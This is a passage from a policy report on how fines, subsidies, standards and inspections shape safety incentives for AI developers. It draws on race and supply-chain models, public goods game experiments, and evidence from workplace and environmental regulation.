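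A subsidy that gives every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a disastrous outcome less likely below the same critical number, but more likely above it. One plausible reason is that a firm that expects to benefit from AGI uses part of the extra money to make a good outcome more likely, whereas a firm that expects to lose is mainly trying to beat the others, and extra money for all of them intensifies that contest.

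This gives a government a reason to consider the number of competitors before it subsidises compute. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris, favours limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain. Support without a limit could be dangerous if it attracts new firms and pushes the industry past the critical number. It would also be hard to tell whether the industry has passed that number, since this depends on how much the firms value winning and how likely they think a disaster is.

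In the model, one firm can also slow the race by credibly committing to be careful, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. Backing a careful developer with cheap compute can instead make its rival more reckless, because the compute makes the careful firm a stronger competitor, while the commitment makes it a weaker one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can also help in some circumstances.

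*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms deploy AGI as fast as they can despite expecting to lose money. It argues that well-designed liability can deter them from deploying uncertified systems, even if nobody could sue after the worst outcome. The leading firm can't be sure whether a failure would be total or merely very expensive, and the same flaw could cause either. The threat of paying for the smaller disaster therefore also discourages behaviour that could cause the larger one. This partly answers the earlier objection that damages can't deter a catastrophe bigger than a company's assets, although a firm that is confident in its system will still give the threat little weight.

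Firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues choose their strategy only once, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Suppose two equally capable firms' profits grow by 20% a year when both race, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as their capabilities. If racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 10% a year, the firms earn more by keeping pace with safety knowledge. The threshold falls to 5% if safety knowledge advances three quarters as fast as capabilities.

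Firms won't necessarily slow down even if doing so would earn them more. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so either can persist once both firms expect it. Faster progress in safety makes restraint possible in more cases, which is an argument for funding safety research that every firm can use. But firms may still race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

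### Incentives in a supply chain

Some AI companies supply others rather than compete with them. Tsoy models a language-model provider and the competing firms that build on its work. Each firm has a target level of safety, which depends on its costs from accidents and safety training, and adds enough training to reach it.

A fine for accidents raises a firm's target amount of safety training data by making accidents more expensive, and a subsidy raises it by making the data cheaper. If doubling the amount of data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, then either doubling that cost through fines or halving the price of data through a subsidy raises the target by 41%.

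A subsidy can fail to raise safety if it goes to the wrong company. Suppose the firms' target is 100 units of safety training, of which the provider supplies 60 and each firm adds 40. If a subsidy persuades the provider to supply 75, each firm adds only 25 and the total is still 100. To raise safety in this case, the government should subsidise the firms. Subsidising the provider raises safety only if it already supplies so much that the firms add nothing. Even when it doesn't raise safety, subsidising the provider may be worthwhile economically, because the companies together would gain if the provider did more of the work, and the government could recover some of the money by taxing them.

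Minimum standards work in a similar way. The firms already reach a safety level of 100, so a standard of 80 for the finished product changes nothing, while a standard of 120 raises safety. In Tsoy's model, a standard reduces safety only if it is so strict that firms leave the market or stop using the AI model.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, also study a provider whose model another company, the specialist, adapts for a particular use, such as healthcare or law. They reach a different conclusion. In their model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe than no standard at all. The provider invests first, the specialist then builds on its work, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety.

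*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* proves that this can happen with an example in which revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the outcomes are:

| Standard | Safety added by provider | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
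| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a standard, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so if the provider invested nothing, the product would reach only 0.25. The standard of 0.49 lets the provider stop investing, because the specialist now has to meet the standard alone before it can sell anything. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, so safety can fall by as much as a quarter.

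Laufer and colleagues prove that, beyond this numerical example, some weak standard for the specialist backfires whenever the two companies share the revenue and their costs follow this pattern. A standard can't backfire if it is at least as high as the safety level the companies would have reached without it, or if it applies only to the provider. With suitable standards for both, the product becomes safer and both companies earn more, because neither can leave the safety work to the other.

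Tsoy says the results differ because the other model uses simpler costs and doesn't represent bargaining and competition directly. The most important difference seems to be how the downstream company responds to the provider's work. In Tsoy's model, the downstream company aims for a fixed total, so the provider can leave some of the work to it even without a standard, and a weak standard changes nothing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the downstream company normally adds a fixed amount, so the provider's work raises the final level one for one. The standard makes the downstream company cover any shortfall instead, which lets the provider free-ride.

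Which model fits better therefore depends on whether, in practice, a provider's customers do less safety work of their own when it releases a safer AI model. If they do, weak standards are probably harmless, but subsidising the provider may be wasteful. If they don't, a subsidy to the provider should make products safer, but a weak standard for its customers is risky. A regulator that doesn't know the answer can reduce the danger by setting standards for both the provider and its customers, above the level the market already reaches.

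### What the government has to observe

In these models, the conditions attached to money usually matter more than the amount. In the first example, a 90% discount on compute for one developer hardly changed the risk of disaster, while a small fine tied to a safety threshold reduced the risk for both developers. In the supply chain, the same subsidy can raise safety or have no effect, depending on who receives it.

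Conditions require somebody to measure safety, however, and most of the models assume this is easy. The fine of 12.5% of the prize works only if the auditor knows exactly how safe each developer is. With the invented rates of false alarms and misses used earlier, the fine would have to be about 21%. The certification scheme in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* has an auditor check developers' spending plans, which are easier to observe than safety. But developers could label capability research as safety research, and a plan doesn't show whether the money will achieve anything.

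The models of supply chains also assume that regulators enforce the rules. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with well-designed audits, sufficiently large fines and a fixed administrative cost. *Both eyes open* (2023) instead treats regulators as organisations that also need incentives. A government could pay them a bounty for every unsafe company they catch, but they would earn nothing from bounties once all companies were safe. It could also pay them in advance and take the money back if they miss an unsafe company. This rewards them for keeping companies safe as well as for catching offenders, but another institution has to check their work.

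Unlike Tsoy's model, the race models include catastrophes, but in them the government would need to know about systems that developers haven't released. When Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds in a related model that if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until a disaster occurs, even when each would stop if it saw the other stop.

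## Experiments on reward and punishment

The models in the preceding sections assume that developers maximise their profits or copy whoever earns the most. Experiments with people test how far these assumptions hold. Most use the public goods game to test whether players contribute more when somebody can reward or punish them. Fewer measure whether the players are better off after paying for the incentive.

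Punishment can increase contributions and still make the group poorer. In the game with 20 tokens described earlier, suppose punishment raises everyone's contribution from 10 tokens to 15. Each player's earnings then rise from 26 tokens to 29. If each player also spends one token on punishing somebody, which takes three tokens from the target, players lose an average of four tokens each. They end up with an average of 25, compared with 26 before punishment.

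### Do people contribute more?

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from 76 papers on public goods games and similar dilemmas. It expressed each result as *d*, the difference in average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. The average was 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for reward, so both clearly increased cooperation. If the two were equally effective, a gap this large would still appear about 9% of the time, so it isn't statistically significant. However, only 33 of the 187 results concerned rewards, so the analysis could have missed a real difference.

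| Type of experiment | Effect of punishment (*d*) | Effect of reward (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Players meet once | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Players meet repeatedly | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Incentive costs nothing to give | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Incentive is costly to give | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Other players give the incentive | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| An outside authority gives the incentive | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The last two rows matter most for governments. Punishment looks weaker when it comes from an authority, but authorities in these experiments could usually punish for free, while players usually had to pay. Once Balliet and colleagues adjusted for cost and other features, who gave the incentive made no significant difference. They suggest that people respond better to a costly incentive because it shows that whoever pays for it cares about the group. But this compares separate experiments, so some other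 feature of the costly ones could explain the better response.

The ratio of the punisher's cost to the target's loss made no detectable difference either. Punishment had a much larger effect when the same players stayed together. In one widely used version of the game, the effect was 1.02 in fixed groups and 0.37 when the experimenter reshuffled the groups after every round.

### Is the group better off?

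The meta-analysis measured cooperation but not earnings. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* measured both, with 7,100 online participants and 360 experimental conditions. The researchers varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20 players), the number of rounds (1 to 30), and whether players could chat. The conditions came in pairs that were identical except that players in one of the two games could pay to punish each other.

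Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. It lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale that allows comparison across different games, where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In a second wave of experiments, which ran new conditions 8 to 12 times each, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

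The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the first wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.78 to 0.44 in one cluster of similar conditions (a 44% loss) and raised them from 0.56 to 0.80 in another (a 43% gain). Some of that range is due to chance, because the highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates will look more extreme than the true effects. In the more precise second wave, the effects still ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain. The researchers attribute roughly a third of the variation in effects to real differences between the games.

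People are bad at predicting which games will benefit from punishment. The researchers trained a statistical model on the first wave, and it explained 53% of the variation in earnings under punishment in the second. The combined forecasts of 53 academics explained 2%, and those of 500 laypeople explained 5%. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model. These results should make anyone cautious about using intuition to predict how a new penalty will work.

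To find out which features mattered, the researchers scrambled the information about one feature at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became:

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | How it changed the effect of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Consistently better |
| Tokens start in the common fund, and players withdraw them | 18% | Better if players can withdraw any amount, worse if they must choose all or nothing |
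| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help, but only if players can chat |
| Players can also reward each other | 4.6% | Consistently better |
| How much a punishment takes from its target per coin spent | Almost none | No clear effect |

Chat probably helps because players can agree on what they expect of each other and whom to punish. Communication had the opposite effect in the earlier model of a reusable threat, where developers that could coordinate could defeat a regulator by all refusing to comply. The two results are compatible because players in the experiment gain when everyone contributes, which gives them a reason to use chat to enforce contributions. Developers that would rather not have a safety standard might coordinate to resist it.

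The study supports having rewards available alongside punishment, but the treatment it tests is punishment. It doesn't show whether a group with only rewards would do better than one with only punishment.

### Direct comparisons

In the best-known comparison, by David Rand and colleagues (2009), groups of four played 50 rounds. Balliet and colleagues calculate an effect on cooperation for this experiment of 1.61 for punishment and 1.41 for reward. Yong (2009) reported in *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* that the groups that could reward each other ended up much richer.

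Rewards may have had an unfair advantage in experiments of this kind. In many of them, one token spent on a reward gives the recipient three. Two players who spend a token on each other then gain two tokens each, even if neither has contributed to the common project, and the experimenter supplies the extra money. *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (Lefebvre and Stenger, 2020) describes its rewards as "a pure redistribution of earnings", but under its rules a reward of one token costs the giver only a quarter of a token. If all four players gave each other the maximum reward, each would gain 22.5 tokens per round, compared with 12 if they all contributed fully to the project. A comparison of earnings under such rules is weak evidence about subsidies, which somebody has to finance in full.

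Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, avoided this problem by making each reward a transfer, so that one player gained exactly what another gave up. Punishments cost both players money. The experiment used groups of four over ten rounds. From its results, Balliet and colleagues calculate an effect on cooperation of 0.87 for reward and 0.32 for punishment, but the estimates are too imprecise to rank the two. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for reward extends to 1.83.

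Using both incentives may work better than using either alone. In *The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2002), one participant proposed how to split $2.40 with a partner they would never meet again. Depending on the version, the partner could then pay to raise the proposer's earnings, lower them, do either, or do neither. Rewards alone hardly changed behavior and punishments alone had some effect, but combining them had a large effect. This may be because the threat of punishment deters the meanest offers, while the hope of a reward encourages people to offer more than the minimum.

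### Incentives from an outside authority

In most of these experiments, players reward and punish each other. Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) observed in *Promoting Cooperation* that research had mainly examined such decentralised incentives. Experiments in which an institution rewards and punishes players are closer to government policy.

*The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game* (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016) analyses a public goods game with 792 participants. Groups of four played 50 rounds, and each player received 20 units per round. In some versions, an institution fined one player after every round, usually somebody who had contributed less than the others. In other versions, it rewarded one player, usually somebody who had contributed more, or did both. The fine or reward was about 20 units, as much as each player received per round.

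Fines raised contributions significantly above those in groups without incentives, but rewards did not. Combining the two worked best, and contributions rose over time only in groups that had both. A reward for one player may be a weak incentive for the other three, who can stop trying once somebody else is well ahead. If so, the result is stronger evidence against prizes for the safest developer than against rewards for every developer that meets a standard.

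Dong and colleagues then examined how each player's contribution depended on the previous round. Their equation is

contribution = *b*₁ × own last contribution + *b*₂ × others' average last contribution + *b*₃ × last reward + *b*₄ × last fine.

On average, *b*₃ and *b*₄ were so close to zero that a reward or fine of 20 units changed the next contribution by less than one unit. Players contributed more after a fine, but fined players had usually contributed less than the rest of the group, and players below the average tended to move towards it anyway. The value of *b*₂ was between 0.52 and 0.55 with each kind of incentive and without any.

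Fines worked by raising *b*₁, which measures how firmly players stuck to their own earlier contributions. A group in which everyone contributes the same amount keeps contributing it if *b*₁ and *b*₂ add up to 1, but its contributions fall by almost two thirds in 20 rounds if they add up to 0.95. The possibility of a fine therefore seems to have kept contributions up, whether or not a player had just paid one. This is encouraging for a regulator that can pursue only one case at a time, provided every developer believes it could be the next one pursued.

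Dong and colleagues found no significant evidence that players imitated the highest earner in their group, as the evolutionary models described earlier assume. Players responded to what the others contributed. The imitation assumption affects the models' predictions of how quickly compliance spreads, but not their calculations of what it costs to pay many compliers or fine a few violators.

Outside incentives can increase cooperation even when they are too small to make it profitable. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, gave 144 Italian students 100 units each. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay 10 units to provide 20 units of benefit to the other members of a group of six. An authority paid 5 units to each student who helped, or took 5 from each who didn't. Either way, a student still earned 5 units more by not helping. In half of the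 sessions, students could also sit out a round at no cost.

The table below shows the results. The last column includes the authority's money as well as the students', so fines count as transfers to the authority and rewards count as expenses.

| Incentive | Can students sit out? | How often participating students helped | Students' average final earnings | Total gain per student, including the authority's money |
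|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 15% | 115 | 15 |
| Fine | No | 55% | 133 | About 55 |
| Reward | No | 32% | 148 | About 32 |
| None | Yes | 21% | 121 | 21 |
| Fine | Yes | 45% | 115 | About 38 |
| Reward | Yes | 49% | 172 | About 48 |

When students had to take part, the fine produced much more cooperation than a reward of the same size. A purely selfish player would have treated the two identically, so the students must have cared about something besides money. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that a fine marks a refusal to help as wrong. When students could sit out, the reward produced about as much cooperation as the fine. They sat out 15% of the time under the fine and less than 2% of the time under the reward. Under the fine, those who had been least cooperative earlier tended to sit out more often.

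Bravo and Squazzoni conclude that rewards combined with voluntary participation are the most efficient arrangement, because students in it earned 69% of the most they could have earned. Students who faced a fine and couldn't leave came second at 67%. Counting the authority's money reverses the order, with the fine creating a gain of about 55 units per student, against 48 for the reward. For AI policy, this suggests that fines suit a law that developers can't escape, while rewards suit a voluntary scheme or a country that developers could easily leave.

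### Side effects

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with participants from 16 places and found that in some of them, players often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. They called this antisocial punishment. One likely motive is revenge for earlier punishment. In Balliet and colleagues' calculations from that experiment, the effect of punishment on cooperation was 2.14 in Australia and 1.64 in South Korea, but approximately zero in Greece, Saudi Arabia and Oman.

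Punishment by a government is safer in this respect, because the government can refuse to fine a developer that meets the standard. But regulators often rely on complaints and information from people in the industry. A careless developer that expects a careful rival to report it might accuse the rival first, so regulators would need to check such reports.

Punishment can also enforce a rule that does no good. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the game so that each unit contributed returned only 0.8 units to the group as a whole. Contributing therefore hurt both the contributor and the group. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round without punishment and 3.4 with it. The extra contributions cost each player an average of 10.8 units over 20 rounds, not counting what they spent on punishing.

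In a second experiment, Abbink and colleagues asked other people to judge how appropriate each contribution was, and paid them for guessing the most common answer so that they would report what they thought others believed. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was best for the group. People seem to apply a general rule that everybody should contribute, and to enforce it without checking whether it helps. The same could happen with AI safety if companies, journalists and regulators all came to expect an expensive test that reveals nothing about danger. A subsidy for that test would also waste money, but peer pressure can keep a useless practice going even if no official ever approved it.

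People may also treat a fine as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had seen lateness as an imposition on the teachers, and the fine made it seem like a service they could buy.

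It is unclear how often this happens. Balliet and colleagues include experiments by Tenbrunsel and Messick in which sanctions reduced cooperation in some versions and increased it in another, but the participants weren't playing for real money. In Bravo and Squazzoni's experiment, which did use real money, a fine more than tripled cooperation even though it was too small to change which choice earned a player the most. Balliet and colleagues conclude that, on average, the direct effect of an incentive outweighs any loss of motivation. They also note that the psychological drawbacks may matter little if a penalty is strong and inescapable. The day-care result is therefore mainly a warning about small fines for behaviour that people already feel bad about.

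Rewards can weaken other motives as well. In *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, Fuster and Meier combined a monetary incentive to contribute with the chance to punish other players. With the incentive, players punished free riders less harshly, and contributions were no higher than without it. Frontier developers also face informal pressure from employees, customers and the press. If a tax credit led these people to see safety as a commercial choice, that pressure might weaken. The credit would then have to make up for the lost pressure before it improved safety overall.

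### When the incentive ends

Governments change, and subsidies run out. Lefebvre and Stenger tested what happens afterwards with 200 people in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round for 30 rounds. During the first 15 rounds, players in four of the five versions could respond to each other's contributions with fines, with rewards, or with points that expressed only disapproval or approval and had no monetary value. They knew from the start when these options would end. Average contributions were:

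| Incentive in rounds 1–15 | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Fines | 15.1 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| Points for disapproval | 12.9 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Monetary rewards | 12.8 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Points for approval | 15.1 | 11.2 | 5.0 |

The paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that rewards had much stronger lasting effects than punishments. In the last five rounds, players who had earlier faced fines contributed the most, and one of the paper's formal results also gives monetary punishment the strongest lasting effect. The abstract seems to rely instead on the finding that people who had received many rewards contributed more afterwards, while those who had received many punishments contributed less. This could just mean that players stayed as generous or selfish as they already were.

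Even the lasting effect is doubtful. After losing their incentives, most groups contributed about as much as groups without incentives had contributed when they started playing. The change of rules may simply have given everyone a fresh start, as Lefebvre and Stenger acknowledge.

Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger (2022), in *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, ran a similar experiment with 120 people, but added five rounds without incentives at the beginning. Fines raised the average group contribution from 21 to 59 out of 80 tokens, and it fell to 31 after they ended. Approval points raised it from 22 to 43, and it later fell to 27. The drop was largest after fines, mainly because fines had raised contributions the most. This evidence covers periods of minutes, but it suggests that a government shouldn't count on either a subsidy or a fine to create a habit that survives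 without it.

Approval points in the first experiment raised contributions as much as fines did, even though they cost nothing. Appeals to people's goodwill can also work. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, obtained high rates of cooperation over many rounds with just a message encouraging people to contribute. Nakagawa and colleagues had less success with a flashing red message that recommended contributing everything, which raised the group average from 20 tokens to 35, well short of the result with fines. The two messages emphasised different things, which may partly explain the different results.

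### Which incentives do people choose?

People may not choose the incentive that works best. Balliet and colleagues include an experiment by Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010), in which groups voted on whether to allow rewards or punishments. The groups typically chose rewards, even though punishment sustained cooperation better. They also cooperated more when they had chosen an institution than when the experimenter imposed the same one.

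Experience can change people's preferences. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let participants move between a group with no rewards or punishments and one whose members could punish and reward each other. Most avoided the second group at first, but by the end nearly everyone had joined it, and contributions there were close to the maximum. Participants could see that its members earned more.

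*Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?* (Zhang, Elvis and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned some players to lead their groups and let them reward or punish the others. The leaders spent their own money to do both. Each method increased cooperation, but punishment sustained it better.

A government that consults AI companies should therefore expect them to ask for rewards, especially since the companies would receive the money. Their preference isn't evidence that rewards work better. But the voting experiment suggests some value in letting developers help design a scheme, as long as the government decides whether it includes penalties. For example, developers could propose which tests should count towards compliance.

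### From students to companies

Participants in the two Strasbourg experiments earned about €20 to €26, and those in the Italian experiment about €11. A frontier developer deciding whether to delay a model may have billions of dollars at stake and lawyers who calculate the cost of a violation. Findings that depend on guilt, gratitude or a wish to fit in are therefore the least likely to apply to such a company. They might still apply to people inside it, such as an engineer who may care about public disapproval even if the finance department doesn't.

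Punishment in these games, as in the welfare models described earlier, destroys money that a government fine would transfer to the treasury. With such a transfer, the players and the treasury in the example at the start of this section would together have had 28 tokens per player instead of 25. So the average fall in earnings in the large online study doesn't imply that fining AI companies would make society poorer. That result is more relevant to boycotts and other punishments that companies might inflict on each other.

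Like those models, the experiments leave out bystanders, and even a small benefit to them can reverse the result. If each extra token contributed in the same example brought outsiders 0.2 tokens, their gain would equal the group's loss, even if nobody received the fines.

The authority in the Italian experiment never made a mistake. Bravo and Squazzoni point out that their fines might have worked less well if some free riders had expected to escape them. The experiment also did not test how people respond to an authority that sometimes fines the innocent.

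The AI race experiments described earlier include a prize for finishing first, but they didn't test rewards or punishments. An obvious next experiment would add fines and subsidies of equal size to such a race, with three to five players, visible rivals and an inspector who makes mistakes. For now, the evidence on incentives comes from experiments in which people lose a little money by cooperating, whereas a developer in a close race could lose the whole market.

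Frontier developers resemble the participants for whom incentives worked best in that they are a small group, face the same rivals year after year, and can talk to each other. Punishment was almost three times as effective in fixed groups as in reshuffled ones, and it raised earnings most when players could communicate. A few companies under continuous supervision may therefore respond better to incentives than a large industry whose members keep changing.

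## What happened in other regulated industries

Governments rarely fine companies at random or experiment by offering similar firms different incentives. Studies of real industries therefore depend heavily on their comparison group, the companies used to estimate what would have happened without the fine or reward.

### Fines on paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit that limited two common pollutants in its wastewater, and had to report its discharges every month. Regulators in 23 jurisdictions made 2,132 inspections and took 44 formal actions without fines, such as notices of noncompliance. They imposed only 24 fines for excess discharges, averaging $48,000.

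In the year after the regulator fined a mill, the chance of a violation fell by 64% across all mills in the state. The extra effect on the fined mill was too small to distinguish from zero, and most of the overall reduction came from mills that hadn't been fined. Managers apparently saw a neighbour fined and concluded that the regulator was willing to punish. Similarly, in the experiment, the possibility of a fine kept contributions up whether or not a player had just paid one. The effect on mills shrank to about 27% in the second year and was no longer statistically significant.

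The size of a fine mattered much less than whether there was one. A 1% larger fine was associated with 0.11% fewer violations, so doubling a fine would cut violations by only about 7%. Enforcement actions without fines had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine.

Regulators usually fine a mill after a bad spell, and some bad spells end by themselves. This probably explains little of the drop in violations after fines, because the average fine came more than five months after the violation, while bad spells in the data faded within about four. Falsified reports also seem an unlikely explanation, because falsification could send employees to prison, and mills reported similar compliance after a fine whether or not an inspector was present. The two-thirds cut is less dramatic in absolute terms, from about 12 violations per 1,000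 monthly readings to four. The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction, because the data include only 24 fines.

Publicity can spread the effect of a fine to more workplaces. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers about companies with large fines, generally above $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared workplaces near those fined just above this cutoff with workplaces near those fined just below it. The two groups should be similar in most respects other than the publicity. One press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, violations fell by 73% at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Employers seem to have feared an expensive reaction from their own workers.

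Large companies may respond to enforcement differently from small ones. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* that paper mills owned by larger firms were less sensitive to inspections and more sensitive to other enforcement actions.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

An inspection can lead to a penalty, and the company also learns from it what to fix. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident. California avoided this problem from 1996 to 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones.

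Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and their injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers counted insurance claims instead of using the companies' own injury logs, because inspectors often make companies keep better logs, which can make injuries seem to rise. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) roughly estimated that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales. The sales estimate was imprecise, however, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to 8.4%.

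California chose the inspected workplaces by lottery, but the researchers didn't know which others had been in the draw, so they had to find workplaces of the same kind and size elsewhere in the records to compare them with. Inspectors also had some discretion over which workplaces they visited. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

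A later study of a federal programme had a proper control group. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded the research, reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years than those not chosen. OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, so the effect of an inspection itself was about 4%, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per workplace. An effect this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented.

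The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9%, over five years. The estimates probably differ in part because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the control group, which makes the simple comparison understate the effect. The researchers specified the analysis behind the smaller estimate in advance, so there is less reason to suspect that they picked a favourable method. Either way, inspections probably help, though perhaps by less than the California study suggests.

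The same paper found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the greatest benefit. Sending them wherever the model predicted the most injuries would have done nearly as well. This gives some support to inspecting safe companies less, provided the regulator knows which ones they are.

### Recognition and lighter inspection

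OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which began in 1982, reward workplaces with good safety systems. Members can fly a special flag and are exempt from routine inspections, though inspectors still come after deaths, serious injuries and complaints. Members report injury rates about 50% below the average for their industries. Arbel cites this figure in support of similar honours for AI developers.

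The figure is weak evidence of what the programme achieves, because a workplace needs a below-average injury rate to join and to remain. Members therefore differ from other companies before the programme has any effect on them, a problem known as selection. Comparing members with their own past doesn't solve it, as Levine explained to Congress. Suppose 100 workplaces each have four injuries a year, the industry average, and all adopt a safety method that does nothing. Two years later, by chance, half of them have three injuries a year and the other half have five. Only those with three can join. The members' injuries are then 25% below both the industry average and their own earlier level, even though the method had no effect.

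GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that OSHA didn't reliably remove sites that no longer deserved membership. Thirty member sites had fatal accidents between January 2003 and August 2008, and OSHA's programme files for them recorded no follow-up. Some had broken safety rules in ways related to the deaths, and one had seven serious violations. The programme grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008 because OSHA had made growth a priority. The audit also found discrepancies between the injury rates that sites reported and those that OSHA staff noted on their visits. OSHA had commissioned an evaluation of the programme's effects, but few sites responded and the design was too flawed to produce reliable results.

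The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a similar scheme called Performance Track from 2000 to 2009. Members had to comply with the law, run an environmental management system, consult the public and set goals beyond legal requirements. In return, the EPA offered public recognition, fewer routine inspections and less paperwork.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) examined a random sample of 40 Performance Track members. On average, these members had improved by 16% on the measures they chose, but five had got worse. Of the 30 that had completed a three-year cycle, only two met all their goals, and the rest most commonly met half. Missing some goals isn't damning, because staff had encouraged members to set ambitious ones. The compliance record is harder to excuse, since about a quarter of all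 members had received a notice of violation in the previous five years, and members had paid about $6 million in penalties. By August 2006, the EPA had not asked any member to leave because of a violation.

Members didn't receive everything they had been promised either. State governments carry out most environmental inspections, and only 11 of 57 states and territories gave members a lower inspection priority. No state granted all four main benefits. For most members the reward was little more than the EPA's endorsement, so the programme's disappointing record is weak evidence against larger rewards.

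Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found no proof that members were cleaner than comparable companies. Members differed in how much they liked to engage with government and community groups. Performance Track also stayed small, with 547 members when it closed, 142 of them owned by five organisations. According to the study, programmes with larger rewards tend to attract fewer participants, because an agency has to demand more before it grants a valuable benefit, and the extra scrutiny puts companies off. RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (2010) was less critical, judging the programme a mixed success and urging the EPA to keep looking for new approaches.

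Both programmes gave up some inspections in exchange for better behaviour that nobody could confirm. If inspections prevent injuries, as the lottery studies suggest, exempting a company carries a risk as well as a benefit. That risk is small at a safe workplace, but a careless one that gets in through luck or good public relations loses the oversight it needs.

### Discounts and certificates

Some governments pay companies directly for adopting safety measures. Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given firms a 5% discount on workplace injury insurance if they set up a safety committee of managers and workers. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) compared participants with other firms that had been equally likely to join, and found that participants' injury rates fell no faster. But among audited participants, those that followed the rules well improved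 more than those that followed them badly. The researchers think the committees probably do prevent injuries, but too few firms ran them properly to affect the average. Another possible explanation is that well-managed firms both follow rules and reduce injuries, whatever their committees do.

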